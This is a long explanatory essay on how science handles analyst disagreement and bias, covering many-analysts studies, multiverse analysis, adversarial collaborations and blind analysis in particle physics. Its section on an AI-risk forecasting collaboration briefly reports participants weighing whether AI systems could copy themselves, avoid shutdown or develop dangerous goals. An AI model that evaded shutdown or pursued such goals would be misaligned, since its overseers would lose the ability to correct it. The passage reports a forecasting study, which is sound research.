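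Breznau and colleagues searched for such pairs, but 71 teams are too few to test many at once. Their simulation suggests that combinations are important. They generated 2,304 models by varying the choices, and although they had specified every model themselves, a regression on 23 decisions explained only about 16% of the variance. The unexplained 95% in the teams' results is therefore weak evidence for mysterious influences on analysts, and better evidence that a reader cannot predict a study's result from a list of its main choices.

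### Running every path instead of recruiting people

The finance project took about 27 years of working time, whereas a multiverse analysis, which runs every defensible specification, needs only one team and a computer. Steegen and colleagues coined the term in 2016 for choices made while preparing a dataset, and Menkveld and colleagues extended it to later choices, such as the statistical model.

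A specification curve, which Simonsohn and colleagues described in 2020, plots the estimates from lowest to highest with their confidence intervals. A grid underneath marks the options behind each estimate. For the tutoring data, the curve would run from 1.3 to 3.0 points, and the grid would show that the four lowest estimates all adjust for last year's scores, so a reader could see at once which choice affects the estimates most.

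Older versions of the idea exist in many fields. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability*, a 2021 review, mentions extreme bounds analysis in econometrics and sets of competing models in hydrology. One advantage of recruiting people, according to the review, is that different teams vary the data preparation, the model and the general method all at once. A multiverse analysis includes only the choices its designer thought of.

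Menkveld and colleagues avoided this by asking their teams which options they had used. For clients' trading revenue, nine forks made 6,912 possible paths, but the organisers ran only those that at least one team had taken. The resulting estimates were about as scattered as the teams' own, but they were poor predictors of what any particular team had reported. A handful of forks can therefore generate a realistic amount of disagreement without capturing how each team reached its answer.

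The psychologists Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad object that a multiverse can also include too many alternatives. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports their argument that most multiverse analyses never justify the alternatives they include, and that a multiverse without careful selection can become an analytic "black hole".

Suppose the pupils in the tutoring data also rated their confidence in maths at the end of the year, and someone adds a fork for whether to adjust for it. Tutoring may raise scores partly by raising confidence, and adjusting for confidence would then remove part of the effect the study set out to measure. The new fork doubles the table from eight rows to sixteen. If the adjustment lowers every estimate by 1.5 points, the range widens from 1.7 points to 3.2 and the median drops from about 2.1 to 1.4. The claim now looks fragile, but the extra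 spread comes from a bad analysis, not from real uncertainty about tutoring.

One remedy is to include only justified options in a multiverse, but researchers disagree about which those are. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg argued for this restriction, and the political scientists Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answered in *Reply to Auspurg* that the fixed-effects models she favours can increase bias as well as reduce it. According to Balaji and colleagues, Heyman and colleagues have proposed asking independent raters which paths are equivalent. That would take the decision away from someone with a stake in the result, but it would again require recruiting people.

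### Researchers' politics and their estimates

A dispute over the immigration study shows that a multiverse's conclusions depend on what goes into it. Before the teams saw the data, the organisers asked each researcher whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. Breznau and colleagues found no significant link between these views and the results. Breznau later reanalysed the data with the economist George Borjas and found a link. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) argue that the first analysis had adjusted for the teams' design choices. If politics influences results through those choices, adjusting for them hides the effect, just as adjusting for confidence hides part of the benefit of tutoring.

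Without that adjustment, the 31 pro-immigration teams reported more positive effects of immigration on support for social policies than the nine anti-immigration teams did. The gap was 0.085 on a standardised scale (standard error 0.031), equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of the adjusted estimates. Combinations of five choices, such as how to measure immigration and which countries to include, accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Other participants, who did not know whose work they were judging, rated both groups' designs lower than those of teams with moderate views.

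The raw averages differed much less, at 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration ones. Borjas and Breznau say the gap becomes large and significant mainly once they adjust for the researchers' academic disciplines. They argue that the adjustment is justified because a discipline may shape both researchers' politics and their methods.

Auspurg and her colleague Josef Brüderl challenged this step in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding* (2026). They report that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results ran against the theory, and that the effect loses significance when they correct it. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, each of the four teams was the only one in its disciplinary category. When a regression adjusts separately for a category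 that contains only one team, the adjustment absorbs that team's average result, so the team can no longer influence the estimated effect of politics. In their response, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) call the charge of a coding error false and stand by their conclusions.

Borjas and Breznau ran 883 specifications on results from the experiment and found an effect of ideology in 88% of them, using a lenient significance threshold of 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 on results from the same experiment and found no effect in 81. Neither result settles whether ideology had an effect, because each depends on which specifications the authors chose. The evidence for an effect is weak, because only nine teams were anti-immigration and the result depends on how the authors sort researchers into disciplines. Borjas and Breznau describe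 their evidence as exploratory.

### Vague questions, different targets and mistakes

Auspurg and Brüderl argue that much of the spread in many-analysts studies comes from vague questions, different estimands and mistakes. They made this case about the soccer study in 2021, when they reanalysed its data with a precisely defined question and found that the results varied only within a narrow range.

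Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, makes a similar point about the immigration study, which he says tested several hypotheses rather than one. Immigration might reduce support for unemployment benefits but not affect support for pensions, and two teams that each reported one of these results would both be right. The spread between their results would then not be error around a single number, so adding it to the standard error, as in the tutoring example, would be meaningless.

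Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agree that researchers should specify hypotheses carefully. But they say they wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, in which researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. On this view, vagueness is part of what the study measures. Someone who reads that immigration does not erode support for the welfare state usually sees one team's interpretation of the question and cannot tell how another team would have interpreted it.

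The two sides are partly answering different questions. Researchers can measure how much of the spread comes from different estimands by grouping the estimates by target and seeing how much spread remains within each group. Gao and Xiao (2026) did this in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, with 150 AI agents that analysed trading in an American stock fund. For the yearly growth of trading volume, the interquartile range was 10.7 percentage points, and nearly all of it came from whether an agent measured volume in dollars or shares. Among agents that had made the same choice, the range was at most 0.25 points. For market efficiency, the most influential single choice explained only 17% of the variance, and a good deal of spread remained within each group of agents that had made the same choice.

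The finance project included a precise question for this purpose, about clients' share of trading volume. The records label every trade as a client's or the exchange member's own, so the calculation should be simple. The nonstandard error was small, at 1.2 points, but not zero. One remaining ambiguity was whether to measure volume in contracts or euros, and 30% of the teams chose euros. Precision also made differences between the answers easier to detect. Thirty-eight teams gave estimates significantly different from the median, more than for any of the vaguer questions.

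Other influences remain even when all analysts estimate the same quantity. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents opposing beliefs about a question and found that their estimates still diverged when they all had to estimate the same prespecified quantity. The agents' estimates also diverged on immigration data that the researchers had shuffled to remove any real link, though less than half as much as on the real data. The narrower second task in the hundred-claim project also suggested that specifying the quantity does not remove all divergence.

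To catch mistakes, someone has to rerun the code. In the immigration study, no team chose to change its results after seeing everyone else's, but some results changed after the organisers could not reproduce them and found coding errors or models that did not match the team's description. In the finance project, an independent agency scored how well each team's code reproduced its reported numbers. The average was 64.5 out of 100, and most code worked either almost perfectly or hardly at all. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 25% smaller nonstandard error. This suggests, but does not prove, that carelessness adds to the spread, since careful teams may also choose more conventional methods.

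Some choices are hard to classify as mistakes or defensible options. Sixty per cent of the finance teams based their trends on percentage changes from one period to the next. Percentage changes compound, so scaling up an average daily change can give a very different answer from measuring the change over a year. When the organisers applied this method to market efficiency, the median yearly trend was −4.56% with yearly data, −200% with monthly data and −23,000% with daily data. The other two methods did not have this problem. A multiverse analysis that weights all these versions equally will show enormous uncertainty, although a statistician could rule some of them out without looking at the trading data.

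The critics are therefore right that the raw spread overstates how much competent analysts disagree about a well-defined quantity. In some cases nearly all of the spread disappears once the quantity is specified, but in others too much remains for vagueness alone to explain.

### Why most analysts can be wrong

The spread cannot reveal an error that all the analysts share. If the five tutoring teams all used a faulty answer key that gave every tutored pupil one extra point, all five estimates would rise by a point and the standard deviation would still be 0.65.

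A majority vote is more reliable than a single analyst only if each analyst is more likely to be right than wrong and they don't all make the same mistakes. If five analysts each have a 60% chance of reaching the right conclusion, independently of one another, the majority will be right about 68% of the time, and adding analysts raises that figure. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right about 32% of the time, and adding analysts lowers it. Analysts who all follow the same textbook make the same mistakes, so even a hundred of them are hardly more reliable than one.

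Real analysts share training, software and starting points. All the immigration teams began by reproducing part of a well-known study that had found no effect, and Borjas and Breznau suspect that this drew later estimates towards zero. They also warn against treating the highly rated designs as the most accurate, because an unconventional model may describe the world better.

Analysts sometimes disagree because they are describing different quantities, and a vote can't settle that kind of disagreement. When clients' trading losses grow from 100 to 110, 79% of the finance teams would report a negative change because the clients' revenue fell, and 21% would report a positive one because the loss grew.

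## Adversarial collaboration between scientists who disagree

To guard against mistakes that like-minded analysts share, an adversarial collaboration brings in someone who expects the claim to fail. The two sides design a study together and record their predictions before anyone has the results.

Suppose one researcher believes that tutoring raises scores by at least two points, and another believes it raises them by at most half a point. If they plan a study together, each will object to any rule about blank papers that seems to favour the other. They also have to work out whether the study can settle their dispute. With 200 pupils in each group, the confidence interval extends about three points either side of the estimate, so any estimate between −1 and 3.5 would be compatible with both beliefs. With nine times as many pupils, it extends only about one point either side. The researchers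 can then agree in advance that an estimate above 1.5 counts against the sceptic, one below 1 counts against the believer, and anything in between leaves the question open.

### Hindsight and the 2001 protocol

In his lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls a dispute with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman. He would design an experiment, get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, and then obtain that result. Within minutes she would find a plausible reason why it fitted her theory. He did the same when she tested his view and the result went against him. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit".

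Kahneman's explanation is that people normally reason forward, from a theory to its consequences. To see beforehand how an unwelcome result could fit their theory, they would have to think of an extra assumption. That is hard, so they provisionally accept that the test is fair. Working backwards to the assumption they need is much easier once they know the result, and they can do all this in good faith.

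*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) includes a protocol for adversarial collaboration. The two sides try to identify results that would change their minds at least somewhat, and each explains in advance how it would interpret results it does not expect. A neutral colleague, the arbiter, records these statements so that nobody can misremember them. The arbiter can also collect the data and settle disagreements about the design. Both sides accept from the start that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose one more experiment after seeing the results.

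Everyone signs the final article. If the two sides still disagree, each writes its own discussion, and the arbiter enforces a length limit. The arbiter also controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate. Mellers and colleagues presented the method as new, but a few months later published an erratum acknowledging that Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had already done something similar.

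Many later collaborations also preregister their predictions and sometimes the threshold for a verdict. In *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom* (2025), for example, the side that expected a problem committed to calling support for restrictions problematic if it reached 20%, a figure the paper describes as somewhat arbitrary.

### Linda the bank teller

The dispute behind the 2001 protocol concerned a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about social justice as a philosophy student. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found that most people think Linda is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This judgment must be wrong, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

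Ralph Hertwig argued that the conjunction fallacy disappears when people estimate how many women like Linda fit each description, provided the wording is clear. He thought some people took "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean everyone in either group, just as an invitation to "friends and colleagues" covers both. He expected the error to disappear if "are" was added after "and", while Kahneman expected it to persist. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data.

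Different students judged each description, and the table gives their average estimates out of 100 women. The error shows up when the estimate for a combined description is higher than the estimate for bank tellers alone.

| Experiment | Unrelated groups that students also judged | Bank tellers | With "and" | With "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| 2 | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
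| 3 | Five | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment came out as Kahneman had predicted. For the second, Hertwig proposed removing the unrelated group, and the error disappeared with his wording. For the third, Kahneman proposed adding five unrelated groups, and the error returned. Neither had expected these extra items to matter. They eventually agreed that the extra items prompt people to make comparisons, which makes the error more likely, but disagreed about the psychology behind it. Kahneman considered the ambiguity explanation "conclusively rejected" by the first and third experiments. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity had mattered less in those two, but thought it explained the second well.

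Later evidence favours Kahneman on this point. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that a 2021 replication again found the error with the Linda story and found no support for the ambiguity explanation. The replication did not find the error with a second story, about a man called James.

Kahneman came to think that messy results like these are a good sign. In all three of his experimental collaborations, both sides made predictions that failed. He argues that theorists don't realise how strongly they favour experiments they intuitively expect to succeed. An opponent counters this bias by pushing for experiments the theorist would rather not run. Neither a multiverse analysis nor a hundred independent analysts could remove the bias, because it affects a study before any data exist.

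### Income and happiness

Kahneman's best-known adversarial collaboration began with two findings that seemed incompatible. In 2010, he and the economist Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income but levels off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, used more than a million real-time reports of people's feelings and found no levelling off. Happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with the same gain in happiness, above $80,000 as well as below it.

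The two researchers reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Mellers as the third party. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) report that the levelling off is real, but only among the least happy 20%. In that group, according to Knowledge at Wharton, happiness rises with income up to about $100,000 and then stops. Among people of middling happiness it keeps rising steadily, and among the happiest it rises faster above $100,000.

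These patterns can average out to a straight line. Suppose that doubling an income of $100,000 adds nothing for the least happy fifth, one unit of happiness for the middle three-fifths and two units for the happiest fifth. The average gain is 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2, or one unit. If a doubling below $100,000 also adds one unit on average, the average line has no bend at $100,000.

The 2010 study found a bend because its measure of happiness had a ceiling. The measure could not distinguish between degrees of happiness, just as a very easy maths test cannot distinguish good pupils from excellent ones. It therefore mostly picked up differences in unhappiness, and the bend is real among unhappy people. Killingsworth and colleagues say that neither earlier study allowed for the way income changes the shape of the happiness distribution. Two scientists who only exchanged hostile comments on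 each other's statistics might never have looked for this change.

The collaboration was less independent than the protocol recommends, because it used one side's existing data and Killingsworth did the analysis himself. Killingsworth and colleagues note that Deaton took no part and that readers should not assume he agrees. The explanation had to fit two already known results, so a stricter test would look for the same three patterns in new data.

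### Two theories of consciousness

The Cogitate Consortium used a much stricter version of the design to test two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, in a sudden surge called ignition. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this broadcast. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its proponents think the relevant network lies mainly towards the back of the brain.

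*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the predictions and design before the consortium released any results. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results for 256 participants, who watched faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each. The consortium used fMRI for 120 people and magnetoencephalography, which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head, for 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

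The theorists helped design the study, but neutral teams collected and analysed the data. For the two non-invasive methods, these teams refined their analysis on a third of the data and ran the final tests on the rest.

| Question | Prediction from integrated information theory | Prediction from workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold information about the picture? | At the back, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Both areas held its category; the back held its orientation, but the prefrontal cortex showed at most a faint trace |
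| What happens while the picture stays on screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Prefrontal activity surges when the picture appears and again when it disappears | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back tracked the duration; none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both surges |
| Which areas become synchronised? | Visual areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | The planned measure supported neither prediction |

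The missing second surge is the most serious problem for workspace theory. A viewer's experience changes when a picture disappears, so the brain should have broadcast the change. Ferrante and colleagues argue that their methods were sensitive enough to detect a second surge. Many prefrontal electrodes responded when the same pictures appeared, and the analysis found the predicted pair of surges at ten electrodes in visual areas.

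The main problem for integrated information theory is the lack of lasting synchronisation at the back of the brain. This evidence is weaker because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. An exploratory measure did find brief links between visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, as workspace theorists had predicted, but the consortium had not planned to use it as the main test. Integrated information theory passed the test on duration, but only because the test required a lasting signal for just one feature. Information about the picture's category lasted, but information about a face's orientation faded after half a second.

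Leading proponents of both theories signed the paper, and each side added its own interpretation. Supporters of integrated information theory emphasised that the back of the brain held the content of experience without needing the front. Workspace theorists emphasised the information in the prefrontal cortex and objected that every picture was plainly visible, so the experiment never compared conscious with unconscious perception. According to the 2026 article *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, workspace theorists also published their own reading of the data elsewhere. The neutral researchers named no winner and invited readers to weigh the evidence.

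*The Consciousness of Neuroscience*, a commentary on the first results in 2023, judged that even if integrated information theory had not won, its rival had certainly done worse. That September, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected to news coverage that presented it as a leading, well-tested theory, and argued that the predictions in the experiment had little to do with its core ideas. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* calls the episode a particularly low point in an often bitter debate.

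The signatories had identified a real limitation, which the consortium acknowledges. Researchers cannot easily test the mathematical core of either theory, so the experiment tested claims about where and when certain brain activity occurs. If a theory and an auxiliary assumption together imply a result that does not occur, at least one of them is false, but the experiment does not show which. A supporter of integrated information theory can therefore keep the mathematics and place the network elsewhere in the brain, and a workspace theorist can decide that a disappearing picture does not trigger a broadcast.

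Kahneman judges such repairs by a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, between those that refine the theory and help it progress and those that only defend it. We can tell which kind a repair is from a series of failed predictions, but not from one. The second round of tests of the same two theories is in monkeys and mice, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) again publishes the plan in advance.

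### Forecasts of catastrophe from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an attempt to apply the method to a question that no experiment can yet answer. The institute recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and two experts in the field. The 11 concerned participants were all experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of the effective altruism community. Both groups read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks in spring 2023.

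The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap narrowed by about five percentage points, but the higher forecast was still more than 160 times the lower one. Many participants said the project's arguments had not caused their changes. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar outcome from an earlier tournament, in which neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

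Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the stalemate. Lack of effort is also unlikely to explain it, although the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant only 31.

Participants also looked for cruxes, defined here as the questions whose answers, usually due by 2030, would change people's forecasts the most. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to demonstrations, while a negative one would reassure the concerned group. But the institute expected one of its best cruxes to close only 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. It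 notes that if a single question could remove most of the disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

The exercise did clarify where the two sides disagree. Both thought AI would very probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They also gave similar odds of some severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, at 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2045, while the sceptics expected this in about 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

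The two groups disagreed partly because sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from cases in which the arrival of a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction. Unlike the consciousness researchers, they had no shared result that could soon count against either side. Most of their short-term questions will not have answers until 2030, and a group that does well on those could still be wrong about 2100.

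### Whether participants change their minds

Kahneman thought people rarely change their minds about anything important. The theorists in the consciousness projects had to promise to take unwelcome results seriously, but he said, "I predict they will go back on this commitment."

In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed researchers who had taken part in such projects. Of the 87 they contacted, 29 replied, who had worked on 13 projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave answers classed as "complicated". Nobody said the results favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough.

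These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration responded. They also depend on respondents' memories of their earlier beliefs. But a small shift in belief can be reasonable rather than stubborn. Three respondents who had served as arbiters said the results usually showed each side to be partly right, in which case neither had good reason to give up its position.

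Recording people's confidence before and after the results gives better evidence. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a collaboration between two camps that disagreed about whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display even more when those faces also belong to a minority in the viewers' community. Large language models organised the competing claims and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined and ran. People did overestimate more in that case, and the two camps' confidence in key hypotheses moved closer together. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the models helped.

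In Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026), a critic complains that such projects are rare and often end with no agreement except that "more research is needed". Isch and colleagues reply that many theories in social science hold only under certain conditions, so it may be wrong to expect a clear winner. The happiness study fits that description. But researchers who suspect their theory is weak may be the least willing to test it with an opponent, so the method may miss the disputes most likely to produce a clear loser. Paid critics, by contrast, can sometimes work without the researchers' consent.

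Adversarial collaborations can take years, even when both sides are willing. Kahneman and the psychologist Gary Klein took six or seven years to agree on when to trust expert intuition, and colleagues on both sides objected to the collaboration. The consciousness project published its full paper almost two years after releasing its first results in the summer of 2023. Most of the participants whom Isch and colleagues surveyed found the work harder than an ordinary project, but 27 of the 29 said they would consider doing it again.

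Kahneman believed that adversarial collaboration could succeed without changing any participant's mind, because other scientists also see the results. He pointed to research on priming, including a famous study reporting that thinking about old age made people walk more slowly. After replications failed, he publicly retracted a book chapter that relied on this work, yet he could not name one important opinion of his that had changed as a result. The priming researchers never conceded either, but he observed that graduate students had learned not to stake their careers on the topic.

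## Blind analysis and parallel teams in physics and cosmology

Blind analysis also helps researchers guard against their own expectations, without recruiting an opponent. They settle every choice in the analysis before they can see the true result. Particle physicists began to use the method regularly around 1990. Some experiments combine it with parallel teams, which analyse the same data separately and compare answers while the result is still hidden.

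### Stopping when the answer looks right

Suppose tutoring really raises scores by one point, and the analysts' code contains two mistakes. One lowers the estimate by three points and the other raises it by two, so the first run shows no effect. The analysts expect a gain of about three points, so they look for a bug. They find the mistake that lowers the estimate, correct it, get an estimate of three points and stop looking. Their correction was honest, but it moved the estimate from one point too low to two points too high. Analysts who had expected no effect would have stopped before finding either mistake.

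*Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes the same habit among physicists, who stop looking for bugs when their result agrees with theory or earlier experiments, rather than when they think they have dealt with every important bias. In a 2005 review, *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman call this "stopping bias" and consider it probably the most common kind of experimenter's bias in their field.

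The evidence that experimenter bias has distorted real results is circumstantial. Four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 agreed with one another but were about 17 km/s too low. Klein and Roodman also examined the history of four quantities in particle physics, such as the lifetime of the neutron. They calculated how many standard errors each result lay from a reference value, then added up the squares of those distances. With accurate standard errors and no bias, the total should be about 83 for this many results. It was 250 when they used the modern value as the reference, but only 131 when they used the average that physicists accepted when each result came out. The experimenters may have worked towards the accepted number, but they may also have shared a technique with an unknown flaw. Klein and Roodman add that they did not choose the four quantities at random.

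Bias can also enter through the rules for which data to keep. In one of Klein and Roodman's examples, a physicist starts with 2,500 background events and applies ten selection rules, each of which should keep 90% of them. About 872 should remain. If the physicist sets each rule while watching the result, and each rule keeps 1% more events than it should, about 963 remain. The excess of 91 events looks like a signal because it is about three times the expected chance variation (√872, or about 30). Klein and Roodman admit that an average bias of 1% is not easy to produce.

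### Ways to hide an answer

The simplest method is to add a secret number to the result. A computer might add 7.4 to every tutoring estimate, so that 3.0 appears as 10.4. If the analysts drop the blank papers, they see 9.8. They learn that this choice lowers the estimate by 0.6 points, but not whether it brings the estimate closer to the value they expected.

They could still favour whichever choice gives the larger effect. The KTeV experiment, which studied the decay of particles called kaons, dealt with this by also hiding the sign. Its software displayed

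$$x_{\text{shown}} = s\,x + C$$

where $x$ is the true result, $C$ is a secret random number and $s$ is secretly either 1 or −1. If $s$ is −1, the tutoring estimate appears as 4.4 before the analysts drop the blank papers and as 5.0 afterwards, so a fall looks like a rise. KTeV had good reason for caution, because two earlier experiments disagreed. It had to reveal the sign early in order to assess its uncertainties, but it revealed the result itself only a week before announcing it.

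An offset works well for a single measured quantity, but not for a search in which a handful of events would be a discovery. For such a search, physicists close off the region of the data where the signal should appear. They look inside only after they have set their selection rules and estimated the background from neighbouring regions. Physicists on experiment E791 at Brookhaven National Laboratory did this when they searched for a forbidden decay of the kaon. They found no events in the region and set an upper limit on how often the decay can happen. Without this precaution, they could have inspected each event and found a reason to keep it or throw it out, since nearly every event has something unusual about it. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) also used a closed region in the search for the Higgs boson, according to Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts*. After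 seeing hints of a new particle in data from 2011, they quarantined part of the data that followed.

A closed region can also hide an obvious signal. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist who spent a long time reducing the background in a search for a rare pion decay, because an earlier experiment had suggested a very low limit on any signal. The signal was about a hundred times larger than that limit, and he could have seen it on the first day.

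In a trial with two groups, researchers can blind the analysis by shuffling the group labels. A computer randomly reassigns "tutored" and "untutored" among the 400 pupils, and the analysts write their code using the shuffled data. They can see how many pupils missed the test, how many papers are blank and how widely scores vary, but any difference between the shuffled groups is due to chance. They then run the finished code on the true labels. But shuffling also hides whether tutored pupils handed in fewer blank papers, which would be a good reason to keep those papers in the analysis.

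Researchers can also add false signals to real data. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada counted neutrons that neutrinos from the Sun had released in a tank of heavy water. For the second measurement, the team included in the data an unknown number of neutrons produced by cosmic rays, which looked almost identical to the ones being counted, and removed an unknown fraction of all events. The analysts could study the whole detector without knowing whether their count matched the first measurement. When they restored the true data, the flux was 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, compared with 5.09 million the first time, a difference well within the uncertainties.

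### Two teams behind hidden offsets

Hidden offsets also let two teams check each other's work without revealing the answer. Suppose team A's estimate of the tutoring effect, without the offset, is 2.4 points. Team B made a different defensible choice about absent pupils and should get 2.1, but it copied some scores from the wrong column and gets 4.0.

| Stage | Offset for A | Offset for B | A sees | B sees |
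|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams work separately | +7.4 | −4.1 | 9.8 | −0.1 |
| Teams compare results | +5.2 | +5.2 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| B corrects its mistake | +5.2 | +5.2 | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Both remove the offset | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 2.1 |

While the offsets differ, neither team can adjust its work to match the other's. After both switch to the same secret offset, the 1.6-point gap between their numbers is the true gap. The teams use nearly the same pupils, so chance can explain only a small difference. They can estimate how small by rerunning both analyses on many random resamples of the pupils. If resampling seldom changes the gap by more than half a point, a 1.6-point gap probably means that one team has made a mistake.

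Neither team knows which number is closer to what people expect, so both have to check their code. If they had seen 2.4 and 4.0 and expected a gain of four points, they might have searched only team A's code for errors.

Klein and Roodman recommend this arrangement, but they don't regard parallel teams as a substitute for blinding. Separate teams are good at catching mistakes, but if they can all see their results, they may all drift towards the expected answer.

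### The muon's magnetism

The Muon g-2 experiment at Fermilab, a physics laboratory in Illinois, used both blind analysis and parallel teams. Muons are heavier relatives of electrons, and each is a tiny magnet. In a magnetic field they wobble like spinning tops, and undiscovered particles would slightly change the speed of the wobble. The number $g$, which is close to 2, describes the strength of the muon's magnetism. The experiment measured the small excess, $a_\mu = (g-2)/2$, by comparing the wobble's frequency with a second frequency used to measure the magnetic field.

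The experiment hid its result from its analysts by altering its clock. The electronics should have run at 40 MHz, or 40 million ticks a second, but people outside the collaboration set the clock to a secret rate, according to *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021), which reported the first result. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) gives the range as 39.997 to 39.999 MHz. The true wobble frequency could therefore lie anywhere in a range 50 parts per million wide, about 400 times the final uncertainty of 0.127 parts per million.

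Five teams then analysed the wobble, each with its own secret software offset on top of the clock's. They used four methods to reconstruct the particles from the detector signals and ten variations of the frequency fit. Once each analysis was complete and had passed an independent review, the teams switched to a common offset and compared results. For one batch of data, the nine most precise analyses agreed to within 0.10 parts per million, compared with a statistical uncertainty of about 0.18 for each. The teams expected close agreement because they used nearly the same muons. They created 200 resampled versions of each main dataset to estimate how much two analyses could differ by chance, and the actual differences were consistent with that range.

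The muon teams had a far more precise target than the teams in the finance experiment, and they could look for the cause of any disagreement before they saw the answer.

While the last three years of data were still blinded, the collaboration found three corrections to its earlier results, one of them for a sign error. All three moved the earlier results in the same direction, and together they shifted the 2023 result by about 0.10 parts per million, roughly half its stated uncertainty. The earlier analyses had also been blinded, but this did not prevent the mistakes. However, because the collaboration finalised the corrections before it knew the new result, it could not have chosen them to make the old and new results agree.

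The collaboration held its unblinding meeting on 20 May 2025, according to Lusiani (2025), and announced the result two weeks later. Fermilab's *Muon g-2 announces most precise measurement of the magnetic anomaly* (2025) gives the final value as 0.001165920705, which agrees with the results from 2021 and 2023.

For two decades, the measured value of the muon's magnetic moment seemed too high for the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. The gap closed because the prediction changed. The older method relies on data from other experiments, while the newer one calculates the most difficult part from first principles on large computers. The 2025 prediction uses the newer method for this part and differs from the measured value by only about 0.6 standard errors. The older predictions still disagree with the newer ones, and Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery.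 Now, Old Results Don't Add Up* (2026) asks whether something was wrong with the experiments behind them. If analysts had kept looking for bugs until their result matched the 2020 prediction, they would have ended up with the wrong number.

### A planted gravitational wave

LIGO, a pair of American detectors, and Virgo, its partner in Italy, look for gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space and time. Before anyone had detected one directly, the two collaborations agreed to let a few members secretly add fake signals to the data. Those members could add none, one or several, and the number would stay in a sealed envelope until the search was complete.

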